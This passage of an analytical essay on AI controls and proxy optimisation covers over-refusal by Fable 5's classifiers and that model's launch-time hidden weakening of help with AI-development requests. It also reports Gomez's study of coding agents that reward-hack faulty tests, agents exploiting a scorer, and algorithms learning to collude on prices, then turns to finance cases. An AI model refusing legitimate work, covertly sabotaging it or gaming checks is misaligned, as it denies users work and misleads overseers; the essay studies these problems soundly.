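The model is about stopping AI, but its formula can also be used to weigh a control's reduction in risk against the growth it prevents. In the version with a ceiling, if a control halves the yearly risk to 0.5% but reduces growth from 10% to 8%, the ratio g/δ rises from 10 to 16, and society can run AI for 11 years. The net gain in expected welfare over never using AI is nearly three times what it is without the control. A control that slows growth can therefore leave people better off even if growth is all they want from AI, because they survive to use it for longer.

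Nobody knows δ, the existential risk from AI in Jones's model, and Jones doesn't claim to. The model also has only one decision-maker, so it leaves out rivals who might keep developing AI if that decision-maker stopped. Its strongest reason for accepting more risk is that medical advances from AI could greatly lengthen people's lives. People would then be weighing a risk to their lives against the chance of living longer, so even those who care little about extra wealth might accept a considerable risk.

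### Refusing legitimate users

Controls on a released model affect people who mean no harm. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, and made this safety margin much larger than for any earlier model. The new classifier it introduced in June flags routine coding and debugging more often, though Anthropic did not give a rate in the announcement.

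The best available figure comes from Fable 5's documentation, as Hua reports it. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line tasks, one in five Fable 5 runs triggered a safety refusal and fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored only 1.6 points higher than Opus 4.8, largely because of these fallbacks. Some of the tasks involve security, so the refusal rate is probably lower in ordinary work.

False refusals are hard to avoid when misuse is rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a classifier blocks 99% of those but also 5% of the others. It then refuses about 50 legitimate requests for every malicious one it stops. That can still be worthwhile if the malicious request could cause a disaster and the legitimate users get an answer from a slightly weaker model, as Fable 5's users do. It is a bad trade-off for a security professional whose everyday work looks suspicious. Anthropic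 lets vetted professionals work without some of the safeguards, so they have to complete paperwork but can still use the tool.

Hidden restrictions are much harder to defend. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker help with requests classified as frontier AI development, without telling the user. Someone comparing training methods could have drawn the wrong conclusion from sabotaged code. After an outcry, Anthropic made these limits visible and told Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the limits altogether.

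### Project Glasswing and the defenders outside it

Another objection is that restrictions deny defenders tools that attackers will eventually get anyway. Project Glasswing is the best test of this objection so far. Under the project, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a group including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation access to Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. They could use it to defend their own software and open-source code. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June.

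Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, have fixed flaws much more slowly. As of May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to such projects and knew of 97 patches, or 6% (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and counted 629 as patched, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

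Outsiders distrust parts of this record. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, finds something "fishy" in the data and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's tallies in September and found 421 patched flaws on one page but 202 in the detailed ledger. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

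Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, uses public records of software flaws instead of those tallies. He compared 13 firms in the Glasswing programme with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms had already barred from its models. The Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

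That last figure is less impressive than it sounds. The number of exploited flaws didn't change, and if a firm discloses twice as many flaws while attackers exploit the same number, the exploited share halves. The result is good evidence that publishing the extra flaws didn't help attackers, but it doesn't show that attacks became rarer. Anthropic also chose the firms and offered up to $100 million in free usage, so the model's ability may not account for the whole increase in disclosures.

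Chinese and Russian firms never had access, so people in other countries who use Huawei or Lenovo products also missed the extra fixes. Independent researchers, who earn bounties by reporting flaws, had no access either. Mosk found that those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch. They stayed just as active but reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other firms' code as before, so those firms gained some of the reports that the Glasswing firms lost.

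Exclusion from Mythos also did less harm than it might have, because weaker models were available. Companies using Opus 4.7 in a new Anthropic security product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though it helped that they were repairing their own code. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mythos is well ahead on some tests, including ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. If its main advantage is in writing attacks, withholding it denied more to attackers than to defenders.

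Open-source software lacked people to check and repair flaws, so giving more people the model would mainly have added to the backlog of unrepaired flaws. Funding maintainers would have helped more. The objection to restricting access is stronger for companies that had their own repair teams but weren't invited to use the model.

### When others have nearly the same model

A restriction on one company's model works only until someone else offers the same ability without it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by seven months on average since 2023. Most leading Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the figure is a fair guide to how far open models lag. For hacking, Mosk cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that two open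 Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, performed like American models released four to seven months earlier.

A head start of that length, counted from Glasswing's launch, would have run out between August and November 2026. Serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks on average to patch, and vendors usually have 90 days before a flaw is published. Large vendors therefore had enough time to benefit, but most of the open-source backlog was still unpatched in November.

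The Fable 5 suspension gave rivals a chance to win customers. According to the newsletter AI Central's *Investor and Informant* (2026), the Chinese developer Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 within a day and presented the ban as proof that foreign customers couldn't rely on American models. Zhipu's shares closed 33% higher the following Monday. The developers in Hua's study mostly moved to another Anthropic model, but Hua could identify only Claude models in their work, so the study could have missed moves to rivals.

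If a control drives malicious users to another model, its effect on total harm depends on how dangerous that model is. Suppose the control halves the harm each malicious user can do with the best model. If the alternative allows 80% of the original harm, total harm falls even if every malicious user switches. If it allows 150%, perhaps because nobody monitors it, total harm rises once more than half of them switch. Open models have so far been weaker than the best closed ones, which favours restriction. But users can remove an open model's safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the model after its release.

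Chinese models may also become less available as an alternative. A column in Business Standard describes reports that China's commerce ministry has talked to technology companies about limiting exports of the country's best models.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue against relying on restriction. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly even when inventions come quickly. They argue that a model often can't distinguish good uses from bad, since a persuasive email might be marketing or fraud. An email filter can judge better because it can check the sender and the link. They also argue that keeping powerful models in a few hands is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure. They favour strengthening society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, which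 they call resilience, through measures such as better defences, incident reporting and research that reduces uncertainty.

Glasswing's results support Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on defences, since fixing a flaw protects against every model, including ones nobody controls. But the programme also relied on restriction to give defenders time. Their argument about slow adoption applies less to attackers, who don't need a hospital's approval or a retrained workforce to use a new tool. And resilience helps little against a harm from which nobody recovers. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely such harms are, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate that well enough to justify drastic restrictions.

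### Rules that favour large firms

Safety rules often carry a fixed cost. If testing a model and documenting the results costs $10 million, that is 10% of annual revenue for a company that earns $100 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. Large developers may welcome strict rules because the rules keep competitors out.

Regulators usually exempt small firms, as California does with its $500 million revenue test. Exemptions also have a cost, which *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) measured. Many French labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees, and an unusual number of firms stay just below that size. The paper estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour and cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

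AI developers would have a similar incentive to stop just below a threshold, but the economic loss would probably be far smaller because the French laws affect ordinary firms throughout the economy, while California's strictest duties apply to a handful of developers. A company whose revenue is doubling every year also has little reason to stop at $499 million to avoid writing a safety plan. A rule that required months of delay would create a stronger incentive, so regulators should worry more about sharp thresholds when the duties are harsher.

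### Who gets to stop a model

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, takes the dangers of Mythos seriously but opposes a licensing body that would decide which models a company may release. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that AI's risks are too varied for a single agency to understand, that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on the agency, and that licensing would concentrate too much power over a technology that the whole economy will use.

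He is nearly as critical of leaving the industry alone. America did well by regulating computers and the internet lightly, but he thinks AI is too different for that record to settle how it should be regulated, and that Mythos makes pure laissez-faire unlikely to work. He proposes a national transparency standard, government testing for national-security risks, and checks on companies' safety claims by private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

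The Fable 5 suspension supports his fear of political pressure. The Business Standard column raises the possibility that the government was coercing a company it disliked, after Anthropic had tried to limit the Pentagon's use of its technology. The law firm Steptoe reports that Ball was unsure of the motive. AI Central adds that Amazon, whose chief executive took the findings to the government, is Anthropic's largest investor and sells competing models. None of this proves bad faith, and Amazon had reasons to keep quiet about the findings because it had billions at stake in Anthropic.

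But officials used existing export powers, not a licensing body, and had no published standard for how serious a weakness had to be. The lack of a licensing regime therefore didn't protect Anthropic from political discretion, and may have left it more exposed. Ball also doesn't say who would act if a private verifier found a model unsafe and the company released it anyway. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Published criteria and a right of appeal would answer much of Ball's objection about power, though they wouldn't give one agency the expertise to judge every risk.

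### Controls that cost little

The objections so far concern controls that withhold a model or some of its abilities. Other controls change the conditions in which an agent works. For example, Thaman's hardened test environment prevented most exploits with almost no loss of useful work.

An even simpler measure is to give the agent a way to report that its task is broken. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave coding agents nine problems with faulty tests, such as tests that rejected valid answers. Gomez ran eight models from five developers under four conditions: with a tool for reporting defects to an independent authority, with a written policy against cheating, with both, and with neither.

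| Condition | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Policy only | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both measures, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely. The agents solved 52.5% of problems, compared with 50.6% with neither measure, and the cost per run didn't detectably change. Of the agents' 154 reports, 153 named the real defect, and the reports included defects that monitoring the agents' visible reasoning had missed.

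Such a channel might have helped with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because if they had reported what they believed about the scorer, a person could have corrected them.

The study is small, and Gomez selected models that already cheated fairly often. The two Gemini models kept cheating under every condition. The agents were also told that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the tool alone doesn't explain the improvement. And the data can't rule out a drop of about five percentage points in the share of problems solved. Still, a measure this easy to adopt doesn't need to work very well to be worth using, and it doesn't require deciding which models are dangerous.

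### What a delay has to buy

Delay is among the most burdensome controls, so it should prevent enough harm to justify the benefit lost. Suppose a month's delay for testing forgoes 10 units of benefit, and there is a 2% chance that the model has a fault that would do 1,000 units of harm. A test that finds such a fault 80% of the time prevents 16 units of expected harm, which justifies the delay, but a test that finds it 20% of the time prevents only 4 units, which does not. Neither test prevents any harm if the developer would release the model whatever the result. This calculation leaves out false alarms.

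A delay can also be worthwhile even if it produces no evidence about the model. Glasswing gave vendors time to repair their software before comparable models spread. How much that time helped depended on how fast they could make repairs, and the benefit would have ended once attackers had an equally good model.

The Fable 5 suspension is harder to justify. On 12 June, officials couldn't know whether the weakness was narrow, so a pause of a few days to find out would have been reasonable. The most informative test was whether older models could do the same thing. Anthropic had already reported by that evening that other public models could find the flaws, and government testers could have checked that claim quickly. The rest of the suspension was spent on a better classifier and an agreement about future releases, neither of which obviously required hundreds of millions of people to lose access.

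OpenAI's next release was less disruptive. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and postponed the wider release. The public had to wait, but nobody lost a tool they were already using, and the partners could work with the model while the government evaluated it. OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but said it shouldn't become the long-term default. Such a delay would be easier to accept, and harder to prolong for other reasons, if it had a fixed end date and a list of the results that would extend it.

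## How optimised proxies fail in finance

Banks and investment firms have optimised measurable scores for decades, and people lose money when those scores are misleading. Their record is therefore a useful check on the claim that stronger optimisation does more damage.

### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

A fund manager wants a strategy that will make money. Nobody can measure that in advance, so managers rely on a backtest, which simulates the strategy's performance on past prices. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio. This is the strategy's average return above that of a safe asset, such as a Treasury bill, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns, with both on a yearly scale. A strategy that beats Treasury bills by an average of 8 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.8.

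In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated how high a strategy's Sharpe ratio can get by luck. If a strategy has no skill and its returns follow a bell curve, its true Sharpe ratio is zero, but its measured ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√y, where y is the number of years of data. Testing 1,000 independent strategies of this kind on one year of data is like taking 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve, so the best one shows a Sharpe ratio of about 3.2 on average. With five years of data, that figure falls by a factor of √5 to about 1.45, which would still impress investors.

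A researcher can easily reach such numbers. A strategy with seven on-off settings has 128 versions, and if their results are independent, the best should show a ratio above 2.6 on a year of data. With five years of data, anyone who tries more than 45 independent versions should expect the best to show a ratio of at least 1, even if all of them are worthless. With two years, the threshold is seven versions. Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) point out that computers can now test billions of variations. A billion independent trials on five years of data would raise the expected best ratio only from 1.45 to about 2.7, so most of the inflation comes from the first few hundred trials.

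Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule, to show how convincing the result can look. They varied the day of entry, the holding period, the size of loss that triggered a sale, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall, which gave 8,800 combinations. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero, because the test did not adjust for the other 8,799 rules.

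### Whether more searching makes it worse

In the simplest case, testing more strategies widens the gap between backtested and future performance without making future performance worse. This resembles the weak form of Goodhart's law. Bailey and colleagues repeatedly generated 1,000 random walks, picked the one with the best Sharpe ratio in the first half, and followed it through the second. The selected walks had an average Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 in the first half and zero in the second.

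Harder selection does hurt if gains tend to reverse. Bailey and colleagues adjusted each random walk so that all ended the period with the same total gain. A strategy that gained more in the first half had to gain less in the second, and the selected strategies lost money, which follows almost directly from the adjustment. They found the same pattern under a milder assumption, that a strategy's accumulated profit drifts back towards its average and makes up half of any deviation in about 138 observations. They conclude that an overfitted backtest, one tuned to accidents in the past data, signals future losses. This holds only where profits reverse, so a past winner may keep winning for a while if profits persist.

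Selection can also do harm in a more general way, because people bet more when a backtest looks better. An investor who follows the Kelly rule chooses the size of bet that maximises long-run growth. For normally distributed returns, the rule sets the portfolio's yearly volatility equal to its Sharpe ratio, so an investor who believes the ratio is 1.45 borrows until volatility reaches 145%. If the true ratio is zero, the typical investor loses about 65% of the money in a year, ignoring interest. If the researcher had tried only 10 strategies on the same five years, the best would have shown a ratio of about 0.7, and the typical loss would have been 21%.

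Few investors bet this heavily, but Bailey and colleagues also warn that overfitting leads to excessive borrowing. The strategies in the example are all equally worthless. More searching increases the loss because it leads people to bet more money on the winning strategy.

### Counting the attempts

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes comparing a strategy's Sharpe ratio with the ratio that the best of all the attempts would be expected to show by luck, instead of with zero, as an ordinary test does. The correction also allows for returns that don't follow a bell curve.

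Suppose a manager reports a ratio of 1.5 over five years. That is 3.4 standard errors above zero, which gives more than 99.9% confidence that the strategy has some skill. If the strategy was the best of 1,000 independent attempts, the right benchmark is 1.45 instead of zero. The ratio is only 0.1 standard errors above that, so the confidence falls to about 54%.

The correction requires an honest count of attempts, which Bailey and colleagues say researchers almost never report. Large fund groups also tend to close funds that do badly, which hides failed attempts even if nobody means to deceive. Keeping some data back for a final test is only a partial remedy, because a researcher whose strategy fails can adjust it and test it again on the same data. A stricter remedy is to announce the strategy before the test data exists. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk,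 who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the next six months of data.

### Pricing algorithms that learn not to compete

Overfitting harms the investor who relies on the backtest, while a pricing algorithm can work as its owner intends and still harm customers. When firms compete, profit is a fair proxy for serving customers, because a shop that charges too much loses them to its rivals. But two algorithms that each maximise profit may both earn more if they stop competing.

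Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple algorithms would find this out for themselves. They used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimate, called Q, of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random. After each period it updates a single entry:

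new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + δ × best Q in the next situation).

Here α is how much weight the algorithm gives to new experience, and δ is how much it values the future.

In the main experiment, two firms sold similar products and could each choose among 15 prices. Each algorithm based its price on both firms' previous prices, so its table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. The algorithms couldn't communicate and started with no information about the market. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and scored the final profits on a scale from 0%, for ordinary competition, to 100%, for a perfect monopoly. Across all their settings for learning and experimentation, the average score was between 70% and 90%.

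High prices alone could mean that the algorithms had failed to learn to compete. To check, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other responded with a cut of its own, and the two usually returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this price war cost the first firm more than it had gained from the cut. When the algorithms had no memory, and so couldn't punish a price cut, profits stayed close to the competitive level. Profits also fell to 16% on the scale when the algorithms gave little weight to future earnings.

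These checks are good evidence of a learned strategy. The algorithms also played almost as well as they could against each other. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, about half of the sessions ended with each algorithm playing a best response to the other, and the average loss from falling short of a best response was 0.2%. Adding competitors weakened the effect but did not remove it. The score fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four, though the three-firm score rose to nearly 75% when the researchers gave the algorithms more time to experiment.

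Better learning therefore left customers worse off, at least in this case. The firms' own tests would not have found a fault, because the algorithms were raising the number their owners cared about.

### How long collusion takes to learn

The main objection is that the algorithms take too long to learn to collude. In a typical setting they needed 850,000 periods to settle down, which would take eight years if prices changed every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique in *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning reaches collusive strategies only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's aims. It also objects that the competitors in these experiments are all committed to the same algorithm.

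Calvano and colleagues accept that speed is an open question, but reply that prices begin to rise long before the algorithms finish learning, and that firms could train them in simulations first. To test such training, they paired trained algorithms with new partners. The profit score at first fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of the cooperation had been specific to the old partner. But the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original pairs took, and regained most of the lost profit.

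Language models may make the objection less important, because they start with some knowledge of how markets work. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pricing agents built on language models into a similar market, and the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small, seemingly innocent changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high the prices went. A firm could therefore cause or reduce the problem without changing the model.

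### Artificial intelligence and artificial stupidity

Financial markets run much faster than shops, and millions of trades can take place within hours. In the working paper *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) moved the experiment to a simulated market for an asset. Two Q-learning speculators know what the asset is worth, while "noise traders" buy and sell at random. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders from both groups. Another group of investors responds to the price but ignores news about the asset's value.

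A speculator who knows an asset is underpriced wants to buy a lot of it, but large orders push up the price and reveal what the speculator knows. If two speculators have this information, both earn more when both keep their orders small. Each is still tempted to trade more than the other, just as competing firms are tempted to undercut each other's prices.

The speculators colluded in every kind of market that Dou and colleagues simulated, by two different routes. The researchers call the first route "artificial intelligence". It arose when there was little noise and plenty of investors who ignored the news, so each speculator could judge from the last price whether the other had traded too aggressively. Both traded gently until the price moved too far, then traded aggressively for about two periods before returning to gentle trading. Shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% of a normal order set off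 similar reactions, while a shock of 0.25% set off none. When the researchers removed the last price from the algorithms' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

They call the other route "artificial stupidity". In a noisy market, neither speculator can infer much from the price about what the other did, so neither can punish the other. Suppose an aggressive order would earn 10 on average and a gentle one 8. If random traders happen to push the price the wrong way, the aggressive order might lose 50, and the algorithm's estimate of its average profit falls below 8. The algorithm then stops choosing that order, so it rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. A lucky result causes no lasting error, because the algorithm keeps choosing the order until its estimate comes back down. Aggressive orders are more exposed to noise, so the algorithms wrongly stop choosing them, and both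 speculators earn more.

In a market with little noise, the speculators captured about 75% of the possible gain from collusion. This raised their profits by only about 10%, because even a perfect cartel of two would earn about an eighth more than two competitors. The effect on everyone else may matter more. However the speculators came to collude, stronger collusion made it harder for others to trade without moving the price and left prices further from the asset's true value.

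In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", which he counts 322 times in the Wharton paper. He argues that to collude is to make a secret agreement, and the paper says there was no agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the second route, which wouldn't count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition either, since it involves no punishment. The word matters in court because competition law mostly targets agreements, but it matters much less to a pension fund that pays a worse price.

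A stronger reason for caution is that the results come from a simulation. The algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, and no real market stays the same for that long.

Stronger optimisation should have opposite effects on the two kinds of collusion. Giving the speculators a longer memory or more information strengthened the collusion sustained by punishment and raised their profits. The other kind comes from poor learning, so an algorithm that explored enough to correct its mistakes should escape it. But if the market is quiet enough for punishment to work, that better algorithm may learn to collude through punishment instead, so a regulator can't assume that either weak or strong algorithms will compete.

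### JPMorgan's changed risk measure

People can also optimise a proxy by changing how they calculate it. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits, and its London staff ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The positions grew so large that other traders nicknamed one of the staff the London Whale. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

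The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013) reconstructed the events at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*. The office measured its risk by value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. In January 2012, both the office and the bank as a whole exceeded their VaR limits. At the end of the month the office adopted a new VaR model, and its reported risk halved from $132 million to $66 million, with no matching change in its holdings. The portfolio kept growing, and by the end of March its net size was $157 billion, about three times its size at the end of 2011.

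JPMorgan's task force (2013) later found that the new model ran on spreadsheets, with data copied in by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when it should have divided by their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. The error made prices look about half as volatile as they were. It isn't clear how much of the fall in VaR the error caused, because the new model differed in other ways too.

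The bank says its staff sincerely believed the old model overstated the risk. The subcommittee put more weight on emails that linked the new model to the need for a lower figure. Either explanation could have led to the same result. Nobody on the desk had a reason to look for an error that halved the reported risk, whereas one that doubled it would have stopped the traders from trading, and they would have complained until somebody found it. The same one-sided correction misled the Q-learning speculators, which rechecked only favourable estimates.

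The risk was visible in other measures. The office broke its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Around the end of February, the bank used a separate measure, part of its capital requirement calculations, to estimate that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was very close to the actual loss. One of the office's senior risk officers dismissed the figures as garbage.

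Pressure on the measures probably made this failure worse. The bank's leaders had told the office to reduce the capital that regulators required for the portfolio. Selling positions would have meant accepting losses, so the traders bought offsetting positions that were supposed to lower the measured risk. This made the portfolio larger and harder to sell. A single case can't show what would have happened under less pressure. Still, the traders could keep making these bets for so long partly because the reported risk had fallen.

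### Knight Capital, where nothing was optimised

Some of the best-known losses from automated trading have nothing to do with proxies. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (2013), which regulates US markets, explained the cause in an order against the firm.

Knight had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, because a technician missed one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had not used since 2003. When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected that they had been filled. It made over four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight's staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new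 software from the seven working servers, which then began to do the same thing.

This software did no learning or search, so optimisation pressure played no part in the failure. It was also not capable in any interesting sense. But it had the authority to trade without limit in Knight's name, and no control stopped it when its orders went far beyond what customers had asked for. A rule that applied strict controls only to advanced or heavily optimised systems would not have covered it.

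### When many firms optimise alike

Each failure so far began inside one firm or in a market with a few traders. Losses can also arise when many firms respond to the same signal in the same way. Suppose 20 funds hold similar portfolios, and any one of them could sell all its holdings and lower the price by only 0.5%. Each fund's risk model would show a manageable loss. If all 20 sell at once and the effects add up, the price falls by 10%, which may force other investors to sell as well.

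Optimisation can make funds alike even if they never communicate. Funds that search the same price history for the highest Sharpe ratio will tend to find the same strategies, including those that did well by chance. Something similar seems to have happened in August 2007, when many funds that traded by statistical rules suffered severe losses within a few days. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, which hurt others with similar holdings and led them to sell too. Khandani and Lo had to infer this largely from simulated strategies, because the funds don't publish their positions.

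AI could strengthen the effect if firms rely on a few suppliers for their models and data. *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and regulators from the largest economies, lists both that dependence and more correlated trading among the main risks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) raises the more troubling possibility that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and then act to make it more likely.

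Some early evidence comes from *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025), in which language models traded with each other in a simulated stock market. The models consistently followed the strategies in their instructions, whether these were to invest cautiously or to chase rising prices. This suggests that similar prompts might be enough to synchronise traders, even without a shared goal of maximising profit.

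Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises*, think AI could make markets more or less stable, depending on the size of the shock. After a small shock, fast and well-informed systems may buy because prices have fallen too far, which would calm the market. After a severe one, each firm's best chance of survival may be to sell before the others do. In both cases, the individual firm is optimising well. They expect that a severe crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours, leaving the authorities very little time to step in.

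## How financial rules match controls to risk

When a crisis can unfold in minutes, regulators have to decide beforehand how strict to be. Many financial rules therefore either tighten automatically when a bank's model turns out to be wrong or limit what a trading program can do, however good it is.

### Counting a model's mistakes

A bank must hold capital, which is money from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Since the 1990s, regulators have let banks calculate part of this requirement with their own value-at-risk models, so a bank saves money if its model gives a low estimate of risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) uses a running count of how often the model was wrong as a safeguard. The Committee sets international standards, which national authorities write into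 their own rules.

Each day the bank's model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. A correct model should therefore average 2.5 breaches over 250 trading days, which is about a year. A model with up to four breaches is in the green zone, and the bank's capital requirement does not rise. With five to nine, it is in the yellow zone, and the requirement normally rises unless the bank can show that the model is sound. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, and the requirement rises by the maximum amount.

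The requirement is roughly the model's risk figure times a multiplier, which depends on the number of breaches.

| Breaches in 250 days | Original multiplier | Current multiplier | Chance for a correct model | Chance for a model that covers only 97% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 (green) | 3.00 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 (yellow) | 3.40 | 1.70 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 (yellow) | 3.50 | 1.76 | 2.7% | 13.8% |
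| 7 (yellow) | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| 8 (yellow) | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| 9 (yellow) | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more (red) | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

If each day is independent of the others, the chance that a correct model has exactly k breaches is

(250 choose k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k).

A correct model has zero to four breaches 89.2% of the time, so it leaves the green zone by chance the other 10.8%. The chance of this happening at least once in five separate years is 43%. A model that covers only 97% of days has three times as many breaches as it should, but it still stays in the green zone 12.8% of the time. The Committee concluded that no single cutoff would keep both errors rare, so it created a middle zone in which the bank can present more evidence.

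The penalty depends on the size of the model's error. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98% of days. If losses follow a bell curve, the loss at the 99% level is about 1.14 times the loss at the 98% level, so raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 roughly restores the intended 99% coverage. For ten breaches, the same calculation gives a ratio of 1.33 and a multiplier of 4, the red-zone value. The Committee acknowledged that heavier tails might call for larger increases.

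The penalty stops growing at ten breaches, so it is too small for very bad models. Suppose a model understated risk by half, as the spreadsheet error in the London Whale case did with volatility. If gains and losses followed a bell curve, the model would have about 30 breaches a year. The multiplier would rise by a third, but the bank would still hold only two thirds of the capital it needed. For a model that bad, the supervisor's power to forbid its use matters more than the multiplier.

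Breaches also tend to cluster, because a model fitted to data from calm markets can be wrong every day for weeks once markets turn turbulent. The Committee allowed a milder response when many breaches have one cause, but only in extraordinary circumstances.

Under the current standard, set out in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, the multiplier ranges from 1.50 to 2.00, so the maximum penalty is still an increase of a third. The lower multiplier doesn't halve the capital requirement, because banks now apply it to a different figure, which is based on expected shortfall (the average loss on the worst days) and has to reflect a period of market stress.

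The new standard also tests each trading desk separately. A desk with more than 12 breaches in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, must stop using its model and calculate capital by a standard formula. A day also counts as a breach if the bank can't produce the profit or risk figure, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data. An AI evaluator could easily copy that rule and count a missing activity log as a failure.

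Another desk-level test compares the daily profits that the risk model predicts from market movements with those that the bank's main pricing systems calculate for the same positions. If the correlation falls below 0.70, the desk can no longer use the model. To regain it, the desk needs a correlation above 0.80, must pass a second statistical comparison, and must have stayed within the limits on breaches for a year. Banking regulators thus set a stricter threshold for loosening controls than for tightening them, which AI developers' rules mostly don't do.

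### A limit on what a model can save

A count of past errors can't catch a model whose errors have yet to show. The Basel Committee's other safeguard, the output floor, therefore ignores the model's record. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more, with its own models and again with the regulators' standard method. It then has to use

max(total from its own models, 72.5% of the standard total).

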